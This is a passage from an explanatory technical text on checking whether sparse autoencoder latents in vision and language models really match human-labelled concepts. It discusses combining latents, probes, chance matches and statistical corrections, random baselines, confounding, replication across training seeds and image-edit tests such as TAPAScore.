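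Scores were notably higher on COCO, whose concepts are fewer and differ more from one another than bird attributes do. With CLIP, the scores of BatchTopK and Matryoshka held steady or rose as the dictionary grew, while those of JumpReLU levelled off at around 2,048 latents. Even on COCO, a better match did not always mean a better group, because the matched latents of some large dictionaries responded less reliably when an object disappeared from the image.

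On the bird attributes, all the SAEs scored well below linear probes trained on the full CLIP outputs. Klotz and colleagues' probes are a reference point rather than the upper bound they treat them as, because an OR of several latents can separate examples that no linear probe can. Still, the gap shows that CLIP's outputs contain information about the attributes that groups of up to three latents do not capture.

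Redundancy also lowered scores, as the small example suggests. For Matryoshka SAEs on COCO, groups of the ten individually best latents scored 0.08 in a dictionary of 256 and 0.16 in one of 2,048. FBMP with a limit of ten scored 0.34 and 0.40, respectively. Klotz and colleagues attribute the higher scores to FBMP's choice of complementary latents. The stopping rule must also explain some of the difference, because FBMP could stop after two or three latents while the simpler method had to use all ten.

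The default is three latents because scores changed little beyond that. When Klotz and colleagues raised the limit to 20 on CUB, half of the groups still had at most five latents, and very few had more than ten. They infer that an SAE has not properly learned an attribute that needs so many latents. Grouping latents also cannot recover a concept the SAE never learned. For "purple underparts", which very few birds in CUB have, none of the four images that most strongly activated the matched group showed the attribute.

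Using a group of latents helps more with splitting than with absorption. Two latents are enough to cover capital and lowercase L, but a latent that has absorbed "starts with S" may cover only one word, such as "short". Adding it to the main S latent barely raises F1, and a group of three can cover only a few such words. In the first-letter tests of Chanin and colleagues, splitting was more common in sparser SAEs, and no SAE's best single latents matched the linear probes.

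### How false positives accumulate

Each latent added by OR brings its own false positives. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect in a neural network that plays the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR). The player puts coloured shapes into four buckets, and a hidden rule determines which bucket accepts which shape. The concepts are the chosen shape and the chosen bucket, which the game records exactly. For each concept, Tan and colleagues kept every latent with a precision of at least 0.8 and joined them all by OR:

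| Concepts | Recall of the group | Precision of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.892 | 0.617 |

Every latent in a bucket's group is right at least 80 per cent of the time, yet the group is right only about half the time. This can happen when latents share their correct firings but make different mistakes. In the extreme case, $n$ latents with precision $p$ all fire on the same positives, and none of their false positives coincide. The precision of the group is then

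$$\frac{1}{1+n\,\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

With $p = 0.8$, four latents are enough to lower the group's precision to 0.5. If each latent found different positives instead, the group's precision would be at least 0.8. The buckets' low precision therefore means that their latents overlap heavily, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an OR can hide such redundancy. Their main summary score also hides it, because the score counts only recall and gives the buckets 1.000. FBMP guards against redundancy because a redundant latent adds false positives without adding correct firings, so F1 falls and the search stops.

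The loss was greater for grammatical categories. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE with about 131,000 latents for the language model LLaMA-3-8B. For each of 17 categories, such as noun or verb, the researchers trained a probe on the latents and ranked the latents by their weight in the probe. They then kept just enough of the top-ranked latents that 95 per cent of the category's words made at least one of them fire. This took four latents for coordinating conjunctions such as "and", 34 for nouns and about 80 for adjectives.

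On short test sentences such as "I see the dog", these groups had an average recall of 0.94 but a precision of only 0.19, so roughly five groups fired on each word and at most one could be right. Some of the errors came from latents that fire on the first word of any sentence, which matter more in short sentences. The selection rule can also cause errors, because it keeps adding latents until it reaches the required coverage, regardless of how many false positives they add.

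### Fitting weights to the chosen latents

An OR is suitable for combining latents that cover different cases of a concept, but not latents that cover different components of it. Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with the possibility that "striped belly" is split into a stripes latent and a belly latent, which are components. Suppose that the stripes latent fires on 250 of 10,000 bird photographs, the belly latent on 6,000 and both on 190, including all 100 that show a striped belly. An OR fires on 6,060 photographs, with precision below 2 per cent. Requiring both latents to fire raises precision to 53 per cent without losing any striped bellies. The other 90 photographs might show birds with a plain belly in view and stripes elsewhere, and no rule based only on whether these two latents fire could separate them from the striped bellies.

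A k-sparse probe can learn such combinations from labelled examples. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, proposed these probes for studying the neurons of language models. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses at most $k$ neurons or latents. If $S$ is the chosen set and $z_j$ the activation of latent $j$, it estimates the probability of the concept as

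$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(b+\sum_{j\in S} w_j z_j\right)}}, \qquad |S| \le k,$$

where training sets the constant $b$ and the weights $w_j$. Suppose that two latents have activations of either 0 or 1 and that both have a weight of 1. Requiring a sum above 0.5 then gives an OR, and requiring a sum above 1.5 gives an AND. A negative weight allows one latent to veto another.

The researcher still has to choose the $k$ latents. One method ranks each latent by the difference between its average activation with and without the concept. This scores latents separately, so it can select redundant ones, just as ranking by F1 can. Another method trains a probe on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, then keeps the $k$ latents with the largest weights. Because of the penalty, the probe tends not to use two latents that carry the same information. Chanin and colleagues chose latents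 this way for values of $k$ from 1 to 15. Gurnee and colleagues describe two more methods. One narrows the set in stages, and the other, for small $k$, finds the provably best set among preselected candidates. In every case, the researcher fits the final weights using only the chosen latents.

Weights help most when each unit responds to many unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the early layers of language models, combinations of a few neurons represent compound words such as "social security", although each neuron also fires on many unrelated phrases. An OR of these neurons would fire on all those phrases, while a weighted sum can be high only when several neurons fire together.

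Weights also helped with the grammatical categories. Bondielli and colleagues trained one classifier on all 498 latents in their groups, and it categorised 87 per cent of words correctly in cross-validation. The OR groups had a precision of 0.19, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the classifier had to choose exactly one category for each word and worked on ordinary texts instead of short test sentences. Still, the result shows that the latents contain far more information about grammar than their combined firings suggest.

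Using activation strength does not always improve the choice of latents. Klotz and colleagues tried a version of matching pursuit that works with raw activations and non-negative weights. On COCO it was competitive with FBMP in small and medium dictionaries, but on CUB it did little better than with an untrained SAE.

The drawback of fitting weights is that the concept's name may no longer describe any single latent. In the bird example, "striped belly" describes the weighted combination, but one latent responds to stripes and the other to bellies. The combination is a new supervised classifier that takes latents as its input, and with a large enough $k$ it becomes an ordinary probe on the whole SAE.

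If the goal is only to detect the concept, the SAE may not be needed. Bondielli and colleagues got an accuracy of 0.88 from a probe on all the latents and 0.92 from a probe on the model's own activations. They argue that the SAE's advantage is that it shows which latents carry the information, not that it detects the concept more accurately. They also cite an earlier study of 113 classification tasks, in which probes on SAE latents did not consistently beat simple baselines.

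To decide whether a label applies to a group of latents or only to a probe built on them, a researcher can compare a weighted probe with a simple OR, which predicts the concept when any of the latents fires. The researcher tests both on labelled examples that were not used to choose the latents or fit the probe. If the OR does about as well as the probe and each latent has high precision, any one latent firing is good evidence for the concept, and the label can apply to the group. If the probe does much better or relies on negative weights, the label applies only to the probe.

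Even when a label fits a group of latents, each latent may need a narrower label. Eleven latents were enough to cover 95 per cent of determiners, such as "the" and "a". Bondielli and colleagues caution that latents for particular word forms could cover such a small category even if none represented the category itself.

### Scoring latents against a probe

Dividing a latent's F1 by a probe's helps to show whether a low score is due to the SAE or to the model's activations. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, define

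$$\text{Normalized F1} = \frac{100}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}} \frac{F_1(\text{best latent for } c)}{F_1(\text{probe for } c)},$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ contains only the concepts for which the probe's F1 exceeds 0.6. A latent with an F1 of 0.45 contributes a ratio of 50 per cent if the probe reaches 0.90, and 69 per cent if the probe reaches only 0.65.

Mencattini and colleagues used this score to study a spatial form of splitting they call fragmentation. DINOv2 divides each image into 256 patches, and an SAE latent can fire on some patches and not on others. A latent that seems to represent grass may not fire on some patches in the middle of a lawn, where other latents fire instead. They attribute this partly to the training objective, which treats every patch separately. Shuffling an image's patches would not change the loss, so the objective does not spatially favor one latent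 that covers the whole lawn over several that cover scattered pieces.

They address this by changing the SAE instead of combining latents after training. In their SPATIAL-SAE, some latents encode what a patch shares with its neighbours and the others encode the rest. The training loss penalises differences between neighbouring patches in the shared part. On ADE20K, a set of photographs with a class label for every pixel, this raised the normalized F1 of TopK SAEs from 57.5 to 65.4. The other three SAE designs also improved. With the same settings, the gains on another dataset, COCO-Stuff, ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 points. However, reconstruction got worse, and for TopK on ADE20K the SAE reproduced 52 per cent of the variation in the activations, down from 70 per cent.

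Letting more latents fire at once did not help. In standard SAEs with a simple sparsity penalty, normalized F1 fell from 51.5 with about eight active latents per patch to 27.8 with about 256, even though reconstruction improved from 41 to 85 per cent.

Even the improved TopK SAE reached about two thirds of the probe's F1 with its best single latents. Grouping latents might recover some of the remaining third, but the score covers only single latents. The score also leaves out every concept that the probe detects poorly. For each class, Mencattini and colleagues count only the images that contain it, so a grass latent that fires on carpets is penalized only when the image also contains grass.

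The ratio can also make a mediocre latent look excellent. A latent with an F1 of 0.60 scores 97 per cent if the probe reaches only 0.62, so researchers should report the latent's own F1 alongside the normalized score.

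## Ruling out chance, selection effects and confounding

A large SAE has so many latents that some will match a rare concept by chance. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 bird photographs show purple underparts, and that an SAE has 16,384 latents, all unrelated to the colour, each of which fires on a random 1 per cent of the photographs. A given latent has about a one in a thousand chance of firing on at least two of the five purple birds, so about 16 latents will reach a recall of 0.4 or more. A researcher who looked only at the best one could easily believe that the SAE had partly learned the concept.

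Chance matters much less when there are more positives. With 100 striped bellies among 10,000 photographs, the best of the 16,384 random latents would typically catch about seven of them, while the "striped belly" latent caught 80.

Searching also inflates the scores of real matches. Suppose that 20 latents each have a true recall of 0.80 and that the researcher measures them on 50 positives. If their sampling errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 0.90 on average, but its expected recall on new photographs is still 0.80. The same inflation occurs whenever a researcher uses the labels to choose something, such as a threshold or a group of latents.

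### Fresh data, shuffled labels and corrections

The simplest remedy is to choose the latent on one part of the data and score it on another. The chosen latent is tested only once on the second part, so its score there is not inflated, although a researcher who does this for 100 concepts still runs 100 tests. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to measure what those latents do. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a three-way split, with 60 per cent of the data for training the SAE, 20 per cent for naming its latents and 20 per cent for testing the names. The parts also have to be independent, because a chance match can carry over if photographs of the same bird are in both.

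Splitting the data leaves too few examples when a concept is rare, since five purple birds would give each part only two or three. Instead of splitting the data, the researcher can shuffle the labels at random, keeping the number of positives the same, then repeat the whole search and record the best score. A few hundred repetitions show how high the best score gets by luck alone.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) scored each latent by the difference in its average activation between two groups of inputs. The best latent's difference was 31.55. Over 200 shuffles of the labels, the best difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. Comparing the best real score with the best shuffled scores accounts for the search over latents, which a comparison with a typical latent's shuffled scores would not do. However, the result depended on the choice of score, because when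 the difference was divided by the latent's own variability, it was larger for shuffled labels than for real ones.

Shuffling also has to keep any groups in the data together. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a bird species the same attribute labels, so a researcher shuffling those labels should move each species' labels as a unit. Shuffling them photograph by photograph could make a latent look significant if it responds to a few species for any reason.

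A third approach is to demand stronger evidence from each latent. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For 16,384 latents and a 5 per cent chance of any false match, each latent needs a p-value below about 0.000003. This is strict, and it can reject many real matches. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Guo and colleagues apply within each of their tasks, instead limits the expected share of false matches among those accepted. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

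$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and accepts the first $k$ latents. With $q = 0.1$, it accepts 100 of 16,384 latents if the hundredth smallest p-value is at most 0.0006 and no later one qualifies. About ten of the 100 could then be false. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents, to limit the same share. A random process generates the copies without using the labels, and they correlate with one another and with the originals much as the originals correlate with one another. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the originals and the copies together. Each latent's score $W$ is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight. A latent that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to get a negative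 score as a positive one, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents in an SAE for the small language model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. With a target of at most 10 per cent false discoveries, the method selected 129 latents, all with scores of at least 0.158. By the method's rule, no more than 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or lower. A latent can miss the threshold because there is too little data, or because another latent carries the same information and receives the weight, so the result doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75 per cent of the latents are noise or spurious correlations. The guarantee on false discoveries also depends on modelling the latents' activations as a bell curve,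 which is a rough fit for latents that are often exactly zero.

A statistically significant match can still be a poor one. With 10,000 photographs, a correlation of 0.05 would pass the Bonferroni threshold for 16,384 latents, but a latent so weakly correlated with striped bellies would be useless as a detector. The top-ranked latent in Enkhbayar's study fired on 74 per cent of inputs. The researcher should therefore report the size of the agreement on fresh data as well as the p-value.

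### Baselines with random parts

Tests with fresh data and shuffled labels cannot show whether the SAE's training contributed to the match. A model's activations contain a lot of information about its inputs, so a direction chosen at random may respond slightly more to striped birds than to plain ones, and that difference is real and will hold on new photographs. To measure what training added, researchers compare the SAE with one that has random parts.

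In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on synthetic activations with known features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions, made 20 features active per sample on average, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. For one of these designs, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features.

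They then made some features much more common than others, as in real data. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features. The other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. Under the distribution they used, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all firings, so an SAE can reconstruct the activations fairly well while missing most of the features.

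Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got much better results on their synthetic data, where the best design reached an F1 of 0.88. One likely reason is that features overlap less in their benchmark's 768 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, compared with about 0.1 in 100 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would be harder because real features are correlated. But real models have far more than 100 dimensions, which should make the features easier to separate.

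For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. They built three baselines, each trained on the same data as the full SAE but with one part held at or near random values:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction is random and never changes. The encoder still learns when each latent should fire.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
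- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to are random and never change. Only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

The baselines scored close to the trained SAEs in the main comparisons, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The interpretability score is how accurately a language model, given a description of a latent, can tell 50 texts that activate it from 50 random ones that do not. The probing score is the accuracy of a k-sparse probe that uses only the most relevant latent to detect a concept, such as the topic of a news story. Editing tests whether changing the latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at one layer, averaged over three training runs.

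| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one, so the main comparisons favor the baselines by using the best one for each task. Across several layers, models and designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the trained SAEs and the baselines were equal.

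The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature orthogonal to the starting direction, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in this model. The decoder therefore has plenty of room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.3. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

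A label describes when a latent fires, and the frozen encoder is the only baseline in which that is largely random, so it seems to me the most relevant baseline for labels. It did worst on one-latent probing, and only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. That is still a lot of latents with plausible descriptions, given that what they respond to was not learned. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionary size alone can inflate probing scores, because among tens of thousands of latents some will match any broad concept.

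In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One version kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens. Another used the model as it was before training. They then trained ordinary SAEs on the activations of each version and had a language model describe 100 latents per SAE and predict where each would fire.

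In the larger models, these predictions were about as accurate for the random versions as for the trained one. In the smallest models, they were less accurate for the random versions. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. The predictions for this control were close to chance.

A random model probably does so well because it still turns the same word into similar activations each time, which lets an SAE find latents for particular words. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each latent responds to and found that latents from random models tended to fire on only one or a few. In the trained models, latents responded to more varied tokens in later layers. A label such as "the word *short*" can therefore be accurate for a random model, and its accuracy is not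 evidence that the model learned anything.

### Why matching scores do fall

Klotz and colleagues ran a similar check on their own scores and got a different result. They compared trained SAEs for CLIP with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The F1 of the matched latents was clearly lower for both baselines than for the trained SAEs. This was true on birds and on everyday photographs, whether each concept had one matched latent or up to three.

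Three other metrics did not separate the conditions reliably. One measures whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another, and it hardly changed on either dataset. Another uses a predictor trained to relate latents to attributes, and it was sensitive on everyday photographs but not on birds. The third measures whether images that are close together in the model's activations stay close together in the SAE's latents. It fell for random activations but was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. The higher score is understandable because random projections can preserve distances well even when no latent has a meaning.

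Several differences between the two studies could explain their disagreement. The baselines of Korznikov and colleagues learn a great deal, while the untrained SAE of Klotz and colleagues learns nothing. The matching score is also stricter than the interpretability score. A latent gets a high interpretability score if any description fits it, but a high matching score only if it fires on the images that people labelled with one particular concept, and on few others. Random text latents can get a high interpretability score by responding to a single word. Finally, the dictionaries of Klotz and colleagues have at most 4,096 latents, while those of Korznikov and colleagues have at least 73,728.

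It is unclear which difference matters most. A frozen-encoder SAE would be a harder test for matching scores than an untrained one, and it might narrow the gap. Korznikov and colleagues examined fully random SAEs for CLIP, but only by inspecting images. They found that trained latents were clearer at some layers and often ambiguous at others. Heap and colleagues also cite a result that favours ground truth, in which Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. A chess position depends on the whole sequence of moves, so a latent that responds to a single token cannot track it.

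Even an untrained SAE matches some concepts, and a larger one matches more because it has more latents to choose from, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained SAE's score in their main results. Suppose that a small SAE scores 0.40 and its untrained twin 0.15, while a large SAE scores 0.45 and its twin 0.25. The large SAE has the higher raw score, but after subtraction the small one scores 0.25 and the large one 0.20. The untrained twin is a stricter standard than shuffled labels because its latents still respond to the real activations. But the difference is an average over all concepts, so it cannot show which individual labels are better than random. Anyone who relies on a single label should make the comparison for that concept.

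A label must beat a random baseline, but that alone is not enough to validate it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested an enrichment rule, which accepts a latent if its concept is more than four times as common among its firings as in the data overall. The rule rejected all 16 null candidates, which included random directions and latents that almost never fire. A separate test removed the contribution of each of the most strongly accepted latents from the model. This specifically damaged the model's predictions of the named concept for 45 per cent of those latents, compared with 0.5 per cent of control latents that fire about as often. Enrichment was therefore informative, but more than half of the accepted latents tested lacked support for the stronger claim that the model uses them for that concept.

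### Confounding

A match can survive every check so far and still be to the wrong concept. Suppose that the "striped belly" latent actually detects sparrows, and that striped bellies are common among sparrows and rare among other birds:

| | Photographs | Latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrows with a striped belly | 80 | 80 |
| Sparrows with a plain belly | 70 | 70 |
| Other birds with a striped belly | 20 | 0 |
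| Other birds with a plain belly | 9,830 | 0 |

This latent has the same confusion matrix as before, and so the same F1 of 0.64. The match would hold on new photographs from the same source, and shuffling the labels would destroy it. But the latent does not respond to stripes at all. Being a sparrow is a confounder because it is correlated with both the label and the latent's firing, which creates an association between them.

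The remedy is to compare positives with negatives that are alike in the suspected correlate. The researcher pairs each striped sparrow with a plain sparrow, and each striped bird of another kind with a plain bird of that kind, then compares how often the latent fires. Equivalently, the researcher can divide the photographs into groups $s$ and average the differences within them:

$$\text{matched difference} = \sum_s v_s\,(h_s - f_s).$$

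Here $v_s$ is the share of all positives that fall in group $s$, $h_s$ is the share of the group's positives on which the latent fires, and $f_s$ is the same share for its negatives. The latent fires on 80 per cent of striped birds and 0.7 per cent of the others, so the unmatched difference is 0.79. With matching, the difference is $0.8\,(1-1) + 0.2\,(0-0) = 0$. A latent that tracked stripes would keep most of its difference after matching.

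Guo and colleagues group their prompts by task, correct answer and length to control for confounding. When they pooled the groups, most of the apparent relation between a latent and the model's output typically came from differences between groups, such as one answer being more probable than another. But matching uses up data quickly, and their evaluation groups contained at most eleven prompts each.

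Matching can exclude only the correlates that the researcher thought of and recorded. If striped sparrows tend to appear in brighter photographs than plain sparrows, a latent for brightness would pass a comparison matched on species. Crude records cause a similar problem because "sparrow" covers many species, and the latent might respond to one of them. Matching on species is impossible if the labels were assigned by species, because no species then contains both a positive and a negative. A researcher can also match on too much. Requiring the same amount of streaking across the whole bird would remove part of what makes a belly striped, and a good latent could then fail.

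A matched set has an artificial base rate, usually one half, so precision and F1 measured on it do not describe ordinary photographs. The researcher needs both agreement on ordinary data, which shows how often the label will be right, and the matched difference, which shows whether the label names the right thing.

Researchers who can create their own examples can design them to remove a confounder. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, looked for latents that respond to motion. A latent that responds only to an object's position can look as if it tracks motion, because a moving object changes position. They made 3,000 videos of a white ball on a grey background and chose the starting points, some off screen, so that the ball was equally likely to be anywhere on the screen in every frame. A latent that depends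 only on position then has the same expected activation in every frame, so its expected covariance with the ball's speed is zero.

With a Bonferroni correction, the test flagged between 13 and 172 SAE latents in each of four video models. It flagged none in DINOv2, an image model that is a useful negative control because it processes each frame separately and so cannot represent motion. The test's name slightly overstates its certainty, because the correction covers all the latents but not the five properties of motion that Li and colleagues tested. A flagged latent also cannot safely be labelled "speed". Li and colleagues caution that the test rules out only position as an explanation, and that the latent may respond to some other aspect of the motion that varies with speed.

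### Replication across training seeds

Researchers can also retrain the SAE with a different seed, the number that sets its random starting weights, and check whether the latent reappears. Changing only the seed shows how much the result depends on those weights.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same activations from Pythia-160M in the same order. They paired the latents one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared, and only 30 per cent for an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents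 in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight.

The share of latents that match across seeds depends heavily on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and more after longer training, and TopK SAEs were less stable than those with a simple sparsity penalty. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3 per cent of latents matched across five seeds in an SAE with only 15 latents. Runs can also match because they started from the same initialisation, which is how *Aligned Training* (2026) explains the apparent stability of one SAE design.

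Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a similar decoder direction. On average, about 75 per cent did. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose found, though the model, the dictionary size and the criterion all differed. Most latents had a match in nearly every other SAE, while a smaller group had a match in almost none.

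The unstable latents fired less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. They also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents. Removing the unstable latents did little harm to the SAE's reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their rarity.

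But the unstable latents were not just noise, because together their directions covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE divides this region differently. One SAE might have separate latents for striped bellies and streaked wings, while another has separate latents for striped sparrows and striped wrens. The striped-belly latent would then have no counterpart in the second SAE, although both SAEs represent the same birds.

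A failed replication does not refute a label, because the label is a claim about when one latent fires, and labelled examples can test that claim directly in the SAE that contains the latent. For example, Paulo and Belrose describe one latent as firing on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10, yet the description predicted the latent's firings with a score of 0.87. On average, though, latents found in more runs had better descriptions.

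A failed replication undermines any claim about the model itself, such as "this network has a striped-belly unit". It also means that we cannot assume the label applies to a retrained SAE. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error, which seems sensible for any paper that draws conclusions about a model from individual latents.

Successful replication doesn't prove the label either. If sparrows are easy to recognise, every training run may produce the same sparrow latent, and researchers could give it the same wrong name each time. Repeating the labelled search in each new SAE tells us more about the label than looking for the same direction. If the best latent for striped bellies reaches a similar F1 on held-out photographs in every run, the method finds the concept reliably, even if the latents point in different directions.

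## Testing labels by changing inputs and activations

A researcher who suspects that the "striped belly" latent really detects sparrows can paint stripes on the belly of a plain gull in a photograph and see whether the latent starts to fire. This tests whether the latent responds to the concept in the input. To test whether the output depends on the latent, the researcher can leave the photograph unchanged, set the latent to zero inside the model and see whether the predicted species changes.

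A latent can pass either test and fail the other, so using it as a detector requires evidence from changing inputs, and steering with it requires evidence from changing its activation.

### Changing one thing in a photograph

Klotz and colleagues built two sets of image pairs for the experiment on inputs. Each pair in synCUB shows the same bird before and after a change to one attribute, such as a breast pattern changed from solid to spotted. They gave an image-editing model the original photograph and another showing the desired attribute, and told it to keep the bird's identity, pose and background. For synCOCO, they had the model remove every object of one kind from an everyday scene. They did not add objects, because a car, for example, rarely fits where a table stood.

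Such edits often fail, so they used a classifier to flag doubtful pairs. They then checked by hand every scene they kept, but only the bird pairs that the classifier had flagged. They kept 2,933 of 3,063 bird pairs and 2,534 of 9,000 scenes. In a later blind check, they rejected about 11 per cent of a sample of unflagged bird pairs, so a similar share of all unflagged bird pairs may be faulty.

To score an SAE on these pairs, they use the groups of latents already matched to each attribute on ordinary photographs. Let $g$ be 1 if any latent in a group fires on an image and 0 if none does. When an edit replaces one attribute with another, the changes in the two groups are

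$$\delta_{\text{add}} = g_{\text{add}}^{\text{after}} - g_{\text{add}}^{\text{before}}, \qquad \delta_{\text{rem}} = g_{\text{rem}}^{\text{after}} - g_{\text{rem}}^{\text{before}}.$$

Each change is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all $P$ pairs gives

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\delta_{\text{add}}^{(p)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{rem}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\delta_{\text{rem}}^{(p)}.$$

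The group for the added attribute should switch on and the group for the removed attribute should switch off, so a good SAE has a positive $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and a negative $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) is the difference:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Suppose 100 pairs change a solid belly to a striped one. The "striped belly" group switches on in 60 pairs and off in 5, so $\Delta_{\text{add}} = 0.55$. The "solid belly" group switches off in 40 and on in 10, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}} = -0.30$. The score is 0.85 out of a possible 2. On synCOCO, which has only removals, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to zero and the highest possible score is 1, so scores on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

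A latent that detects sparrows but is labelled "striped belly" would score about zero, because the edit leaves the species unchanged. So would a latent that fires on every image. Klotz and colleagues also found scores near zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations on both datasets. An untrained SAE can match some labels by chance, but a chance match does not make its latents respond when the attribute changes.

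A latent for stripes anywhere on the bird could still pass, since painting stripes on the belly adds stripes to the bird. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues measured how often an edit changed the groups matched to attributes it wasn't meant to affect. These groups switched on or off in 21 per cent of cases on synCUB and 12 per cent on synCOCO. They consider this low and conclude that these unintended changes cannot explain the high scores. That is reasonable, because random switching in both directions would cancel out in the average. But 21 per cent is high for anyone claiming that a latent responds to only one attribute.

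The edited images may also be unusual for the model. The classifier that Klotz and colleagues used for filtering was less accurate on them than on the originals. Its F1 score, computed over all labels together, fell from 0.58 to 0.42 for birds and from 0.63 to 0.42 for scenes. So a latent may fail to respond because the image looks artificial, not because its label is wrong.

### Better matches, weaker responses

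Matching scores are not enough to validate labels, because SAEs that match the labels better can respond worse to edits. As dictionary size increased for TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's outputs for birds, their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply while their matching score was still rising. On everyday scenes, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs all responded less reliably in the largest dictionaries, although their matching scores had held steady or improved.

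The decline may occur because larger dictionaries contain narrower latents. A group of latents for striped sparrows, wrens and finches could match the "striped belly" labels well, but none of them would fire when stripes appear on a gull. Klotz and colleagues did not test this explanation. They recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but that advice may not hold for every model. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and Matryoshka SAEs trained on its bird outputs responded best at the largest sizes.

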